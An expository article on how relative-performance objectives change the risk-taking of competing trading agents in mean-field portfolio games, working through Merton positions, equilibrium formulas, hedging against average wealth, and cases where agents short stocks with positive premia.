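# Relative-performance objectives and risk-taking among competing trading agents

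## What does it mean to score a trading agent against the average?

A relative-performance objective rewards an agent for its own wealth minus a share of its population's average wealth. The agent can be a fund manager, a bank's trading desk or a computer program. Since about 2010, a line of work in mathematical finance has treated competition under these objectives as a game in which each agent's best portfolio depends on the others' portfolios. A central question is whether comparison with the average makes agents take more risk.

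Frei and dos Reis (2011), in *A financial market with interacting investors*, say that whether a client should be satisfied with a fund manager who made 4% last year depends on how much risk the manager took and how the markets did. Managers have their own reasons to watch their rivals. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, mention careers, pay contracts and the wish to attract clients' money.

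Suppose two agents, A and B, can each put money into the same risky stock or a riskless account, and each is told to beat the other. This competition could lead A to hold more or less of the stock than it would if B did not exist. A might hold more because it has to take a chance to pull ahead. The discussion paper *Relative Performance Equilibrium in Financial Markets* reaches that result for a market with a few informed fund managers, who choose riskier portfolios than they would if they cared only about absolute performance. But A might also be cautious, since it can guarantee a tie by copying B.

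Copying B can require A to take a position in the market. If B has $100 in the stock and A has nothing in it, A falls behind every time the stock rises. A can avoid falling behind by also holding $100, whereas the safe holding for a lone agent is zero. If B had bet against the stock, A's safest course would be to bet against it too. Each agent's choice therefore depends on the other's. Analyzing their choices further requires specifying exactly how much risk each agent will accept and what "beat the other" means.

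### Risk tolerance and the Merton position

Economists usually describe choices under risk with expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each level of final wealth, and the agent picks the portfolio with the highest average utility over all possible outcomes. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent turns down fair bets.

CARA utility (for "constant absolute risk aversion") is the exponential function

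u(x) = −exp(−x/δ),

where x is final wealth and δ is the agent's risk tolerance, the inverse of its risk aversion. Utility here is always negative, and closer to zero is better. Risk tolerance is a sum of money. For an agent with δ = $100, a coin toss that wins or loses $10 is as unattractive as a certain loss of about 50 cents; with δ = $1,000 the equivalent loss is about 5 cents. These figures are the same for a rich agent and a poor one, because extra starting wealth multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor and leaves the ranking of portfolios unchanged. Under CARA utility, then, the amount of money an agent puts at risk does not depend on its wealth. The main alternative, CRRA utility ("constant relative risk aversion"), uses a power or logarithmic function, and there it is the fraction of wealth at risk that stays fixed.

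An asset's risk premium, μ, is its expected return above the riskless rate. Its volatility is the standard deviation of its return over a year. Lacker and Zariphopoulou split the volatility into two parts, σ and ν, which matter separately once there are rivals; for a lone agent only the total variance σ² + ν² counts. Suppose that the riskless rate is zero and the agent keeps a sum π in the stock for T years. Its final wealth then follows a normal distribution with mean x₀ + πμT, where x₀ is its starting wealth, and variance π²(σ² + ν²)T. For CARA utility and normally distributed wealth, maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing the mean minus the variance divided by 2δ:

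x₀ + πμT − π²(σ² + ν²)T/(2δ).

The expected gain grows in proportion to the holding and the penalty for risk grows with its square, so there is a single best holding:

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²).

This is the Merton position, after the economist Robert Merton. With a risk premium of 6%, σ = 20% and ν = 0, it comes to 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 times δ. An agent with a risk tolerance of $100 holds $150 of the stock, and if it owns only $80, it borrows the other $70. The position does not depend on the length of the investment period. If volatility were 40% instead of 20%, the same agent would hold only $37.50. Wealth can fall below zero in this set-up, which is a known drawback of exponential utility even without competition.

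### The objective and the competition weight

To add the comparison, Lacker and Zariphopoulou have each agent maximize the expected value of

−exp(−(X − θX̄)/δ),

where X is the agent's own final wealth and X̄ is the average final wealth of all the agents. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the competition weight. It sets how much of the average the objective subtracts. The expression inside the brackets can also take the form

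X − θX̄ = (1 − θ)X + θ(X − X̄),

which is a mix of absolute wealth, X, and relative wealth, X − X̄. At θ = 0 the agent ignores the others and holds the Merton position. At θ = 0.5 absolute and relative wealth count equally, and at θ = 1 only relative wealth counts.

The weight θ can reverse which outcome an agent prefers. In a good year, for example, the agent might end with $110 while the average is $120, and in a bad year it might end with $90 while the average is $70. At θ = 0 the good year scores 110 and the bad year 90. At θ = 0.5 the scores are 50 and 55, so the agent slightly prefers the bad year. At θ = 1 they are −10 and 20.

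This objective rewards an agent for its margin over the average, with no bonus for finishing first. In a tournament, by contrast, an agent just behind the leader might gamble heavily because finishing far behind is penalized no more than finishing close behind, whereas the exponential objective penalizes it much more.

The average here includes the agent's own wealth. Some versions leave it out, which looks more natural, and Lacker and Zariphopoulou give an exact conversion between the two. The choice is worth checking in small groups, but it hardly matters when there are many agents. With two agents, a weight of 0.5 on the rival's wealth is equivalent to a weight of 0.67 on the average of both and a risk tolerance one third lower. With 100 agents, a weight of 0.5 on the others' average wealth becomes about 0.503, and the risk tolerance falls by about half a percent.

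### Shocks, rivals and equilibrium

In the simplest version of the game, all agents trade one stock. In the more general version, each agent trades a different stock, and the random part of each stock's return has two sources. A common shock, with volatility σ, affects every agent's stock, as a change in interest rates might. A stock-specific shock, with volatility ν, affects only that stock. If σ = 16% and ν = 12%, the variances add to give a total volatility of 20%, and the Merton position is still 1.5δ.

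The two sources matter very differently to an agent that compares itself with others, because own shocks largely cancel in an average. If 100 agents each hold the same amount of such a stock, own shocks contribute only 1.2% volatility to the average holding, while the common shock still contributes its full 16%. The average therefore moves mostly with the common shock, and an agent can follow it only through the part of its own stock that moves with that shock.

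Forbidding agents to buy each other's stocks is a simplification, but real investors do often specialize. Lacker and Zariphopoulou cite research that attributes this to familiarity, the cost of learning about new assets, trading costs and solvency rules, among other causes. *Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) also gives each agent its own stock, and cites evidence that investors mostly trade what they already know. Frei and dos Reis, like most writers on the subject, assume that the market is big enough that the agents' trades don't affect prices, which is harder to defend for large populations.

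Each agent's best holding depends on the others', so the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Lacker and Zariphopoulou look for equilibria in which each agent fixes its holding at the start and never changes it. No agent in such an equilibrium can gain by switching to any other trading strategy, including one that changes its holding over time. In the equilibrium they find, each holding is the Merton position plus a competition term, which disappears when θ = 0.

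An equilibrium does not always exist. Frei and dos Reis prove that when all agents face the same trading restrictions, there is exactly one equilibrium within a class of well-behaved strategies. They also construct a case with unequal restrictions that has no equilibrium. In that case, one agent follows a risky strategy that suits it well. Another measures itself against the first but may not make the same trades, so it cannot hedge against swings in the first agent's returns, and those swings ruin it. An approximate equilibrium exists if the less restricted agent gives up a little expected utility.

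A mean-field game simplifies the laborious calculation for many agents by replacing each agent's rivals with one average. To solve it, we guess how average wealth will respond to the common shock, work out each agent's best holding on the assumption that no single agent can influence that average, and compute the average those holdings would produce. If it matches the guess, the result is a mean-field equilibrium. Agents can still differ, and Lacker and Zariphopoulou draw each one's starting wealth, risk tolerance, competition weight and stock at random from a distribution that describes the whole population. The average remains uncertain because the common shock does not cancel out, however many agents there are.

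### Where the model came from

Gilles-Edouard Espinosa's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic Control Methods for Optimal Portfolio Management* (2010), treated the problem as one of investors who look at each other. In slides from June of that year, *Optimal investment under relative performance concerns* (Espinosa and Touzi, 2010) showed first that if all agents have the same CARA utility and can buy the same assets, each one invests like a lone agent whose risk tolerance is δ/(1 − θ). A competition weight θ of 0.5 doubles the holding, from 1.5δ to 3δ in the example above, and the holding grows without limit as the weight approaches 1.

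The slides also cover agents that each trade a separate asset. The effect is weaker when these assets are less correlated, and with independent assets it vanishes as the population grows. Espinosa and Touzi found that, in the large-population limit, both the expected growth and the volatility of average wealth rise with the competition weight. They concluded that concern for relative performance encourages financial bubbles, but their model does not establish this because its prices follow a fixed random process that heavier buying cannot push up.

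*Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Concerns* (Espinosa and Touzi, 2015) proves that exactly one Nash equilibrium exists in each of two settings. In the first, agents may hold any portfolio and can have quite general utility functions. In the second, each agent faces limits on what it may hold, all agents have CARA utility, and the assets have constant expected returns and volatilities.

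Lacker and Zariphopoulou took their objective largely from this work. They added separate stocks, exposed to both common and stock-specific shocks, and as far as they knew were the first to apply mean-field games to portfolio choice. They found that competition always raises the holdings of CARA agents, but this result depends on their assumption that every stock has a positive risk premium. Liang and colleagues later found cases in which an agent's best strategy is to short a stock it expects to rise. According to the survey in *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* (2026), others have since added sudden price jumps, networks of comparison and different measures of risk. Most models took prices as given until Fujii (2025), in *Mean-Field Price Formation on Trees with a Network of Relative Performance Concerns*, required supply to equal demand.

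### Four meanings of "more risk"

Espinosa and Touzi's slides use "risk" for both the size of an agent's holding and the volatility of the whole group's wealth. Either can change without the other, and people might also use "risk" to mean two other quantities.

The signed holding, π, is the amount of money an agent has in its asset. It is negative when the agent shorts the asset, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. The absolute size of the holding ignores the sign, so a $150 short position is as large as an ordinary $150 position. The variability of relative wealth is the standard deviation of X − X̄, or how far above or below the average the agent is likely to end up. Population exposure, M, is the average of σπ over all agents, and it measures how strongly average wealth moves with the common shock.

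The table works these out over one year for a large population trading a single stock with a volatility of 20%.

| Situation | Signed holding | Absolute size | Variability of relative wealth | Population exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent holds $150 | +$150 | $150 | $0 | $30 |
| Every agent holds $300 | +$300 | $300 | $0 | $60 |
| One agent shorts $150, the rest hold $150 | −$150 for that agent | $150 | $60 for that agent | $30 |
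| Half the agents hold $150, half short $150 | +$150 or −$150 | $150 | $30 | $0 |

When every agent doubles its holding, the group becomes twice as exposed to a crash, but no agent is any more likely to fall behind the others. A supervisor who watched only the gaps between agents would miss this added risk. The lone short-seller in the third row has a lower signed holding than its rivals, so by that measure it takes less risk, but its relative wealth swings by far the most. In the last row, the group's gains and losses cancel out, although every agent has as much money at stake as in the first row.

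When each agent trades a separate stock, matching the others' holdings does not remove all the variation in its relative wealth. If every agent holds $150 of its own stock, with σ = 16% and ν = 12%, population exposure is $24 and each agent's relative wealth has a standard deviation of $18. That $18 comes from shocks to the agent's own stock that its rivals' stocks do not share.

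## Why does competition raise every holding when all assets have positive premia?

In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's equilibrium for CARA agents, the competition term cannot be negative if every stock has a positive risk premium. Deriving that equilibrium for a very large population takes a few lines of algebra, because an agent's choice depends on its rivals only through their population exposure, M.

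### One agent's best holding

Suppose all the other agents have chosen fixed holdings. Their own shocks cancel in the average, so average wealth after T years is a known amount plus M times the common shock. If M is $30, a common shock one standard deviation above its mean makes average wealth $30 higher than expected after one year. A single agent is too small to change M.

The agent holds a sum π in its own stock. Call X − θX̄, the quantity inside its utility function, its score. The common shock moves the score by σπ − θM, because the agent's own stock gains σπ while the average it subtracts gains θM. The agent's own shock moves the score by νπ. The two shocks are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the score over T years is

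[(σπ − θM)² + ν²π²]T.

The holding also adds πμT to the expected score. A CARA agent maximizes the mean minus the variance divided by 2δ. After dividing by T and leaving out what the agent cannot influence, it maximizes

πμ − [(σπ − θM)² + ν²π²]/(2δ).

One more dollar in the stock adds μ to the expected gain and [σ(σπ − θM) + ν²π]/δ to the penalty for risk. At the best holding these two amounts are equal, which gives

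π = (δμ + θσM)/(σ² + ν²).

The part with δμ is the Merton position, and the part with θσM is the competition term.

An agent's holdings depend on its rivals' wealth only through the uncertainty in that wealth. The rivals' starting wealth and expected gains shift the agent's score by a fixed amount, which does not affect a CARA agent's choices. An agent that starts far behind the average therefore holds exactly as much as an otherwise identical agent that starts ahead, and takes no extra risk to catch up.

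This calculation compares only fixed holdings. Lacker and Zariphopoulou also let the agent trade in any way it likes during the period. They solve this problem with a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the highest expected utility the agent can still reach from each level of wealth with a given time left. The best holding is still the same π at every date and level of wealth. Past gains and losses don't affect the agent's choice, and future shocks follow the same distribution every day, so the agent faces the same problem each day.

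### Making the holdings consistent

In equilibrium, M has to equal the exposure that the agents' best holdings produce. To find it, multiply the formula for π by σ and average over all agents. With E[·] for the average over the population, the result is

M = φ + ψM,

where

φ = E[δμσ/(σ² + ν²)] and ψ = E[θσ²/(σ² + ν²)].

The number φ is the population exposure that would result if every agent held its Merton position. The number ψ is an average of the competition weights in which each agent's θ is multiplied by R = σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of its stock's variance that comes from the common shock. It measures feedback: if population exposure goes up by $1, the agents' responses add another ψ dollars. Since θ and R both lie between 0 and 1, so does ψ. When ψ is below 1, the equation has one solution,

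M = φ/(1 − ψ),

and each agent's equilibrium holding is

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + [θσ/(σ² + ν²)] × φ/(1 − ψ).

Under the assumptions, risk tolerances and premia are positive and no σ is negative, so φ cannot be negative. M and the competition term therefore cannot be negative either. If enough stocks had negative premia, M could fall below zero and the competition term would change sign.

In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's formula, competition raises the holding of every agent with a positive competition weight, except those whose stocks do not respond to the common shock (σ = 0). These agents keep their Merton positions however competitive they are, because their stocks do not help them follow the average.

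Suppose all agents have a risk tolerance of $100 and a competition weight of 0.5, and each trades its own stock with a premium of 6%, σ = 16% and ν = 12%. The Merton position is $150. If everyone held it, population exposure would be φ = $24. The common shock accounts for 64% of each stock's variance, so ψ = 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. Equilibrium exposure is then 24/0.68, or about $35.30, and each agent holds about $221.

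The equilibrium can also be calculated by adding up rounds of responses. If everyone starts at $150, each agent's best response is $198. If everyone holds $198, the best response is $213, then $218, and so on towards $221. Population exposure grows in the same way, as φ(1 + ψ + ψ² + …) = φ/(1 − ψ). The rounds are only a way to do the arithmetic, since the agents choose their holdings at the same time.

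### The competition term as a hedge

A risk-averse agent buys more of a risky stock when others have done so because the agent in effect owes θ times the average wealth, and this debt grows when the market does well. Lacker and Zariphopoulou note in their proof that the agent solves the same problem as the writer of a liability, such as a bank that has sold a contract whose payout depends on the market. The bank would buy assets that gain value when the payout rises, and so does the agent.

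In the single-stock market with θ = 0.5, every agent holds $300 in equilibrium, twice the Merton position. An agent that held only $150 while the others held $300 would have a riskless score. If the stock rose by 10%, the agent would gain $15, but average wealth would rise by $30, and half of that is subtracted from its score. If the stock fell by 10%, the two effects would cancel again. Because the stock has a premium of 6%, an agent with a risk tolerance of $100 wants to add the same $150 that a lone agent would hold, which brings its holding to $300.

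So the first $150 covers the debt and the other $150 is the ordinary Merton position. Competition doubles the one-year standard deviation of the agent's wealth from $30 to $60, but the standard deviation of its score is still $30, the same as a lone agent's.

When stocks have their own shocks, the hedge is imperfect. In the earlier example, with σ = 16% and ν = 12%, each agent's debt moves by θM, about $17.60, for each standard deviation of the common shock. Cancelling that movement entirely would take about $110 of the agent's stock. But each dollar of stock also exposes the agent to the stock's own shock, which is unrelated to the debt, so the holding that makes the score least risky is only 64% of the full hedge, or about $71. The agent then adds its Merton position of $150.

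The size of this hedge does not depend on the agent's own risk tolerance or on its stock's premium. In the same population, an agent whose stock had a premium of almost zero would still hold about $71 of it, and so would a very cautious agent. Both would hold more than they would alone, to make their scores safer rather than to earn a higher return.

*Mean Field Portfolio Games* (Fu and Zhou, 2021) studies a similar market with power utility and finds that one standard way to set up a lone investor's problem gets the hedge, and therefore the equilibrium, wrong once there are rivals and stock-specific shocks. The method lets the investor choose its exposures to the two shocks separately, but an agent with one stock cannot change one exposure without changing the other. The resulting formula omits the share R from the feedback term but is otherwise correct. In the CARA example, the same mistake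 would change ψ from 0.32 to 0.5 and the holding from $221 to $246.

### When everyone trades the same stock

If all agents trade one stock, μ and σ are the same for everyone and ν is zero. Then φ is δ̄μ/σ and ψ is θ̄, where a bar marks the population average, and the equilibrium holding simplifies to

π = [δ + θδ̄/(1 − θ̄)] × μ/σ².

This is a Merton position for an agent with a different risk tolerance. Lacker and Zariphopoulou call the expression in square brackets the effective risk tolerance. It depends on the agent's own δ and θ and on the other agents' risk tolerance and competitiveness. If all agents are identical, it reduces to δ/(1 − θ), which Espinosa and Touzi had found earlier.

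With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, identical agents hold 1.5δ when the competition weight θ is 0, 3δ when it is 0.5, 7.5δ when it is 0.8 and 15δ when it is 0.9. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.5δ to the holding, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 7.5δ. When the weight is high, small errors in setting it therefore have large effects on the risk the group takes.

When agents differ in risk tolerance, competition can raise their holdings by different proportions. Suppose half the agents have a risk tolerance of $50 and half $150, and all have a competition weight of 0.5. Without competition, the cautious agents would hold $75 and the bold ones $225. With competition, they hold $225 and $375 in equilibrium. Both holdings rise by $150, which triples the cautious agents' holdings but increases the bold agents' by only two thirds.

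The gap between the two groups is still $150, so no agent's relative wealth is more variable than before. Population exposure has doubled from $30 to $60. When all agents in a single-stock market have the same competition weight, competition always adds the same amount to every holding, and the agents share all of the extra risk.

Agents with different competition weights have different holdings. An agent with a competition weight of θ = 0 stays at its Merton position in any population, while competitive agents hold more. The average holding still depends only on the average risk tolerance and the average competition weight. It is the same whether every agent has a weight of 0.5 or half have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

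### Responding to rivals

An agent's holding goes up if its rivals become more risk-tolerant, become more competitive or gain access to better stocks. All three changes increase M, the size of the movements the agent has to hedge. Lacker and Zariphopoulou describe the larger holding as an effort to "keep up" with a population that is more willing to take risk.

In a single-stock market, an agent with a risk tolerance of $100 and a competition weight of 0.5 holds $300 when the market averages match its own values. The table shows how its holding changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

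| Change | The agent's holding |
|---|---|
| None | $300 |
| The agent's own competition weight rises to 0.8 | $390 |
| The agent's own competition weight rises to 1 | $450 |
| The rivals' average risk tolerance rises to $200 | $450 |
| The rivals' average competition weight rises to 0.8 | $525 |

In this example, the rivals' objectives affect the agent's holding more than its own objective does. Raising the rivals' average weight to 0.8, with the agent's own objective unchanged, increases its holding more than making the agent care only about relative wealth. Someone who controls one trading agent can choose its θ, but much of its risk-taking depends on what other people choose for their agents.

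The quality of the rivals' stocks matters only when agents trade different stocks. Lacker and Zariphopoulou measure quality by the ratio μ/σ, a form of the Sharpe ratio, which compares an asset's premium with its risk. In the example with separate stocks, each agent holds $221. If the premium on every rival's stock doubles to 12%, the rivals buy more and M doubles to about $71. The agent then holds $291 of its own stock, although that stock's premium and risk have not changed.

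Population exposure also depends on which stocks the more competitive agents trade. Suppose that half the population has a competition weight of 0.8 and half 0.2, and that the common shock makes up 90% of the variance of some stocks and 10% of the others. All stocks have the same premium and total volatility, and all agents have the same risk tolerance. Then ψ is 0.37 if the more competitive agents trade the stocks with the 90% share, and 0.13 if they trade the others. Population exposure is 38% higher in the first case, even though the objectives and stocks are the same in both.

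### Why the common shock matters

If identical agents each trade a separate stock with the same parameters, the equilibrium holding is

π = δμ/[(1 − θ)σ² + ν²].

Competition removes a fraction θ of the common variance from the denominator and leaves the variance from each agent's own shock unchanged. When all agents hold the same amount, a fraction θ of each agent's common gains and losses cancels out of its score. The gains and losses from its own shock remain because the average does not contain them.

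The table gives the equilibrium holdings for four kinds of stock. Each has a premium of 6% and a total volatility of 20%, so a lone agent would hold 1.5δ of each.

| Competition weight | σ = 20%, ν = 0 | σ = 16%, ν = 12% | σ = 12%, ν = 16% | σ = 0, ν = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5δ | 1.5δ | 1.5δ | 1.5δ |
| 0.5 | 3δ | 2.21δ | 1.83δ | 1.5δ |
| 0.8 | 7.5δ | 3.07δ | 2.11δ | 1.5δ |
| 0.9 | 15δ | 3.54δ | 2.22δ | 1.5δ |
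| 1 | no constant equilibrium | 4.17δ | 2.34δ | 1.5δ |

Even a modest amount of own risk limits the effect of competition. With σ = 16% and ν = 12%, the common shock still makes up most of the variance, but a competition weight of 0.9 multiplies the holding by 2.4, compared with 10 when there is no own risk.

In the last column there is no common shock, and competition has no effect. Average wealth is then known in advance, so subtracting a share of it does not change a CARA agent's holding. The agents still compete, in that each one's utility falls when the others do well, but none can reduce that loss by changing its own holding.

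In the middle columns, competition makes relative wealth more variable. Take σ = 16%, ν = 12% and δ = $100. When the agents ignore each other, each holds $150 and its relative wealth has a standard deviation of $18 over one year. When they care only about relative wealth, each holds $417 and the standard deviation is $50. Agents that care only about their position in the group move further from it because the common shock disappears from their scores at θ = 1. The stock then looks less risky to each agent, so each buys more until the remaining own risk makes further buying not worthwhile.

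### When there is no equilibrium

The equation M = φ + ψM has no solution when ψ = 1, because M would have to equal M + φ. Lacker and Zariphopoulou show that no constant equilibrium exists in this case.

In the single-stock market, an agent with θ = 1 can remove all risk from its relative wealth by holding the average amount of the stock. But the stock has a positive premium, so the agent gains by holding some more. The best addition is its Merton position, which is $150 if its risk tolerance is $100. Every agent therefore wants to hold $150 more than the average, which is impossible for all of them at once.

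If the agents can change their holdings over time, the same contradiction arises at every moment, because each could still copy the average at that moment and add $150 to it.

An equilibrium can exist even when agents have a competition weight of 1. It fails to exist only if ψ = 1, which requires that all agents care only about relative wealth and that no stock has a shock of its own. With σ = 16% and ν = 12%, for example, an equilibrium exists even if every agent has θ = 1. In a single-stock market, a small share of agents that care about absolute wealth is enough to restore an equilibrium, but the holdings in it can be very large. If 99% of agents have θ = 1, 1% have θ = 0 and all have a risk tolerance of $100, the competitive agents hold $15,150 each and the others $150.

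The model assumes that agents can borrow without limit at the riskless rate and never go bankrupt, and that their purchases do not move prices. Real traders would reach their lenders' limits or push up the price long before their holdings reached a hundred times the Merton position. The very large holdings that the formula gives at competition weights close to 1 are therefore better read as a result of these assumptions than as a forecast of what traders would buy.

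### What "unique" covers

Lacker and Zariphopoulou prove that when ψ is below 1 there is exactly one constant equilibrium, in which holdings stay fixed. Their theorem does not rule out a second equilibrium in which holdings change over time. For example, all agents might buy more after good news because each expects the others to do so. If such an equilibrium existed, the formula for π would describe only one of several possible outcomes.

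Lacker and Zariphopoulou leave this as an open problem. They expect that a version of their proof would cover holdings that follow a schedule fixed in advance, but not necessarily holdings that depend on wealth.

For a single stock, the hedging argument shows that there is only one equilibrium, given technical conditions on how wildly the agents may trade. At every moment an agent can hold θ times the average holding, which cancels the effect of the average on its score and leaves it with a lone investor's problem. Its best holding is therefore always the Merton position plus θ times the current average holding. Averaging over all agents leaves only one possible average holding, which is the same at every moment. The imagined equilibrium in which agents buy after good news fails because an extra $1 of average holdings leads them to add only θ̄ dollars on average, too little to sustain the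 increase. This agrees with Espinosa and Touzi's proof that a finite group of agents without trading restrictions has exactly one equilibrium.

The argument fails when stocks have their own shocks, because an agent can then no longer exactly cancel the effect of the average. For this case, Fu and Zhou show that every equilibrium corresponds to a solution of a system of stochastic equations, so they can count equilibria by counting solutions. When premia and volatilities are constant, they find that Lacker and Zariphopoulou's constant equilibrium is the only one among bounded strategies, meaning those whose holdings never exceed some fixed limit, even if they respond to time, wealth or past prices.

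Fu and Zhou write out this proof for power utility, where agents compare themselves with a geometric average and choose fractions of their wealth. For exponential utility, they give the corresponding equations and state that the same method solves them, but omit the details. The result very likely also holds for CARA agents with ψ below 1, but this relies on their remark rather than a published proof. If premia and volatilities vary randomly, Fu and Zhou's existence and uniqueness results require small enough competition weights.

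Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2024), in *Mean field games with unbounded controlled common noise in portfolio management*, let each agent's holding in the single-stock game depend on its wealth, the time and the distribution of everyone else's wealth. For exponential utility and the usual comparison with the average, they find the same constant holding, δ/(1 − θ) times μ/σ². The constant holding therefore does not result from considering only constant strategies. They construct one solution and prove that two functions used to build it are unique, but they do not prove that the equilibrium is unique.

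*Mean Field Portfolio Games with Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2025) criticizes the field for often taking uniqueness for granted, though it is "highly nontrivial". It proves uniqueness for Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate attitude to risk from willingness to postpone consumption, but CARA agents do not have these preferences.

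## When do agents hold less, or short an asset that is expected to gain?

Competition makes an agent hold less of its own stock when that stock tends to fall as its rivals gain, because a larger holding would make the agent more likely to fall behind. If the rivals' gains and losses are large enough, the agent shorts the stock even though it expects the price to rise.

### The sign rule

An agent that faces a population exposure of M does best to hold

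π = (δμ + θσM)/(σ² + ν²).

The denominator is always positive, so for any agent with a positive competition weight, the competition term has the sign of σM. The term is positive if the common shock moves the agent's stock and the average wealth in the same direction, and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. An agent shorts a stock with a positive premium when

θσM < −δμ.

This rule follows from Lacker and Zariphopoulou's formula, although they do not state it, because their assumptions rule out negative values of M and σ. When ψ is below 1, M = φ/(1 − ψ) whatever the signs of the premia and of σ. The signs matter only when ψ = 1, where premia of opposite signs could make φ zero and every value of M would then be consistent.

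Since 1 − ψ is positive, M has the same sign as φ, the exposure that the population would have if every agent held its Merton position. Competition therefore shrinks or reverses the positions of agents whose Merton positions would gain from common shocks that hurt the population. It enlarges the positions of agents whose Merton exposure to those shocks has the same sign as the population's.

An agent can short a stock that it expects to gain only if its rivals are trading something else. If all the agents trade the same stock, they all take the same side. When that stock has a negative premium, an agent would short it even without rivals, and competition makes every short position larger. *N-player and mean-field games in Itô-diffusion markets* (Hu and Zariphopoulou, 2021) describes this case for a single stock whose expected return and volatility change over time. Each agent's holding is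 its effective risk tolerance multiplied by a market term that is the same for everyone. When the market term is negative, competition makes agents "invest less", which means that their holdings become more negative and they have more at stake.

### A population that is short on balance

Suppose half of a large population trades stocks with a premium of 2% and the other half trades stocks with a premium of −6%. Every stock has σ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1. All agents have the same competition weight θ and a risk tolerance of δ = 1, so the holdings are multiples of the risk tolerance. For agents with δ = $100, a holding of 0.4 means $40.

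Without competition, the 2% agents hold 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 and the −6% agents are short 1.2. The average holding is −0.4, which gives φ = 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The common shock accounts for 80% of each stock's variance, so ψ = 0.8θ and

M = −0.08/(1 − 0.8θ).

The 2% agents' equilibrium holding is therefore

0.4 − 0.32θ/(1 − 0.8θ),

and the −6% agents' holding is −1.2 minus the same competition term. The table shows how both change as the competition weight rises.

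| Competition weight | Holding of the 2% agents | Holding of the −6% agents | Population exposure | Average absolute holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −1.20 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | −1.47 | −0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.625 | 0 | −1.60 | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | −0.31 | −1.91 | −0.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | −2.23 | −0.29 | 1.43 |
| 1 | −1.20 | −2.80 | −0.40 | 2.00 |

The 2% agents hold none of their stock at θ = 0.625 and short it at any higher weight. At θ = 0.8 and δ = $100, each is short $31 of a stock that it expects to rise, and loses an average of 62 cents a year as a result. But the short position makes each agent much less likely to fall far behind average wealth, because it gains when the market falls, which is also when the −6% agents make money and raise the average. If a 2% agent instead held the $40 that a lone agent would hold, its score would have a standard deviation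 of about $26 over one year, compared with $12 with the short position.

Whether the 2% agents take less risk than they would alone depends on whether risk is measured by their signed holding or by its absolute size. As θ rises, the signed holding falls steadily, while the absolute size shrinks to zero at θ = 0.625 and then grows. The absolute size exceeds the Merton size of 0.4, which a lone investor would hold, only when θ is above 0.83. Between 0.625 and 0.83, the agents are short but have less money at stake than a lone investor would. At θ = 1, they have three times as much at stake as a lone investor, in a short position on which they expect to lose money.

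Less risk-tolerant agents are the first to short because they have smaller Merton positions but the same hedge. In the population with θ = 0.5, the hedge is a short position of 0.27. A 2% agent with δ = 1 holds 0.13 of its stock. A single agent with half that risk tolerance would be short 0.07, and one with twice that risk tolerance would hold 0.53.

### Two agents in a bull or bear market

Liang and colleagues found a case of shorting in a model where a stock's return over one period can take only two values. The market is in either a bull or a bear regime, and agents choose their holdings without knowing which. Every stock is more likely to rise in the bull regime. Given the regime, the stocks move independently, so the regime acts as the common shock. Each agent trades its own stock and a riskless account that pays no interest.

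The agents have the same exponential objective as before, but their preferences are "forward". An agent starts with its present utility function and updates it each period as it learns about the market, instead of fixing a utility function for some final date. Within each period, the agent still picks the holding that maximizes the expected exponential utility of its score. Liang and colleagues note that the shorting also occurs with an ordinary utility function and a fixed final date.

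In the example, the bull regime has a probability of 0.6, and the two agents differ only in how likely their stocks are to rise.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the stock rises in the bull regime | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Probability that the stock rises in the bear regime | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Return if the stock rises or falls | +10% or −10% | +10% or −10% |
| Risk aversion, 1/δ | 10 | 10 |
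| Competition weight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Implied overall probability of a rise | 50.4% | 35.6% |
| Implied expected excess return | +0.08% | −2.88% |

Liang and colleagues report that Agent 1 holds −0.0098, though solving their equations with these inputs gives −0.0097. Without competition, it would hold +0.0080. If we scale the risk tolerance from 0.1 to $100, Agent 1 is short about $10 instead of holding $8, and Agent 2 is short about $540, compared with about $300 if it ignored Agent 1.

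Agent 1 shorts its stock because Agent 2 gains when Agent 2's own stock falls. Agent 1 then does badly by comparison, and exponential utility gives bad outcomes extra weight. With Agent 2 short 0.54, an outcome in which Agent 2's stock falls counts about 1.6 times as much in Agent 1's decision as one in which it rises. Agent 2's stock falls more often in the bear regime, so Agent 1's stock is slightly less likely to rise in those outcomes. Reweighting therefore lowers the chance that Agent 1's stock rises from 50.4% to 49.7%. Because the stock gains or loses the same 10%, Agent 1 shorts it whenever the reweighted chance is below 50%.

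The premium in this example is tiny, with an expected gain of 0.08% against a standard deviation of 10%. If the link between the stocks stayed the same, Agent 1 would stop shorting once its premium rose above about 0.13%. The example therefore proves that shorting is possible, but gives little reason to expect large short positions.

The effect is small partly because the correlation between the two stocks is only 0.06. Suppose instead that Agent 1's stock rises with probability 80% in the bull regime and 6% in the bear regime, and Agent 2's with probability 56% and 5%. This raises the correlation to 0.38 without changing the overall probabilities or the premia. Agent 1 then shorts 0.144, about 15 times as much as in the original example.

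Agent 1's short position also has a limit in this model. However large Agent 2's short position becomes, Agent 1 can at most disregard every outcome in which Agent 2's stock rises. In the original example, Agent 1's own stock still has a 48.1% chance of rising in the remaining outcomes, so Agent 1 never shorts more than 0.07. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about a rival with almost no risk aversion, whose position grows without bound while the other agents' responses stay finite. In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's model, by contrast, the hedge grows in proportion to M.

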